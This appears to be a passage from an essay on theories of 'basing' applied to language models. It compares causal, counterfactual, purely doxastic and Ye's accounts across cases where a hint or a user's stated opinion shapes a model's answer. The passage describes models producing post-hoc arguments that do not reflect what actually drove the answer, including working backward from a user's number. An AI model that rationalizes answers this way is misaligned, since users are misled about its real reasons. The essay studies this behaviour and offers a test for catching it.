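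| Case | Causal | Counterfactual | Purely doxastic | Ye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95, explained by carrying | No | No | Yes | No |
| A hint changes the answer, and the argument does nothing | No | No | Yes | No |
| A hint produces an argument, which produces the answer | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| The model works back from the user's 4 to a cosine of 0.8 | No | No | Yes | No |

The purely doxastic theory requires only that the model regard its stated reason as good support for its answer, so every case qualifies. This is a strong objection to using the theory here, because any model that believed its own explanations would count as answering for the reasons it gives, whatever the experiments above showed.

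The other theories differ mainly on cases where a hint led the model to produce an argument. On causal theories, the answer is based on the argument because the argument led to it. On a counterfactual theory, the answer is based on the argument if the model would have answered differently without that argument. If the model would instead have written a different argument for the same option, the hint is a better candidate for the basis of the answer.

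Theories also differ on whether the hint itself is a basis for the answer. On a simple causal theory it is, because it helped produce the answer. Ye requires that the model also take the hint to support the answer, and denies that anyone can base a belief on something they think is irrelevant to its truth. On this view, a model that treats the professor as an expert bases its answer partly on her opinion, whether or not it says so. If a run of earlier (A)s causes a model to drift towards (A), its answer may have no basis.

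Whether a stated reason entitles a speaker to a claim is a separate question. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to prove that 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone who doubts the answer can use it to check. The argument that starts from a cosine of 0.8 doesn't entitle anyone to its conclusion, because that conclusion was the only support for the 0.8.

A user can try a version of the counterfactual test without access to the network by showing the model that a step in its argument for option B is false. If the model produces a new argument for B every time she refutes the last one, she has good reason to look for something else in the prompt that favours B, such as her own stated opinion.
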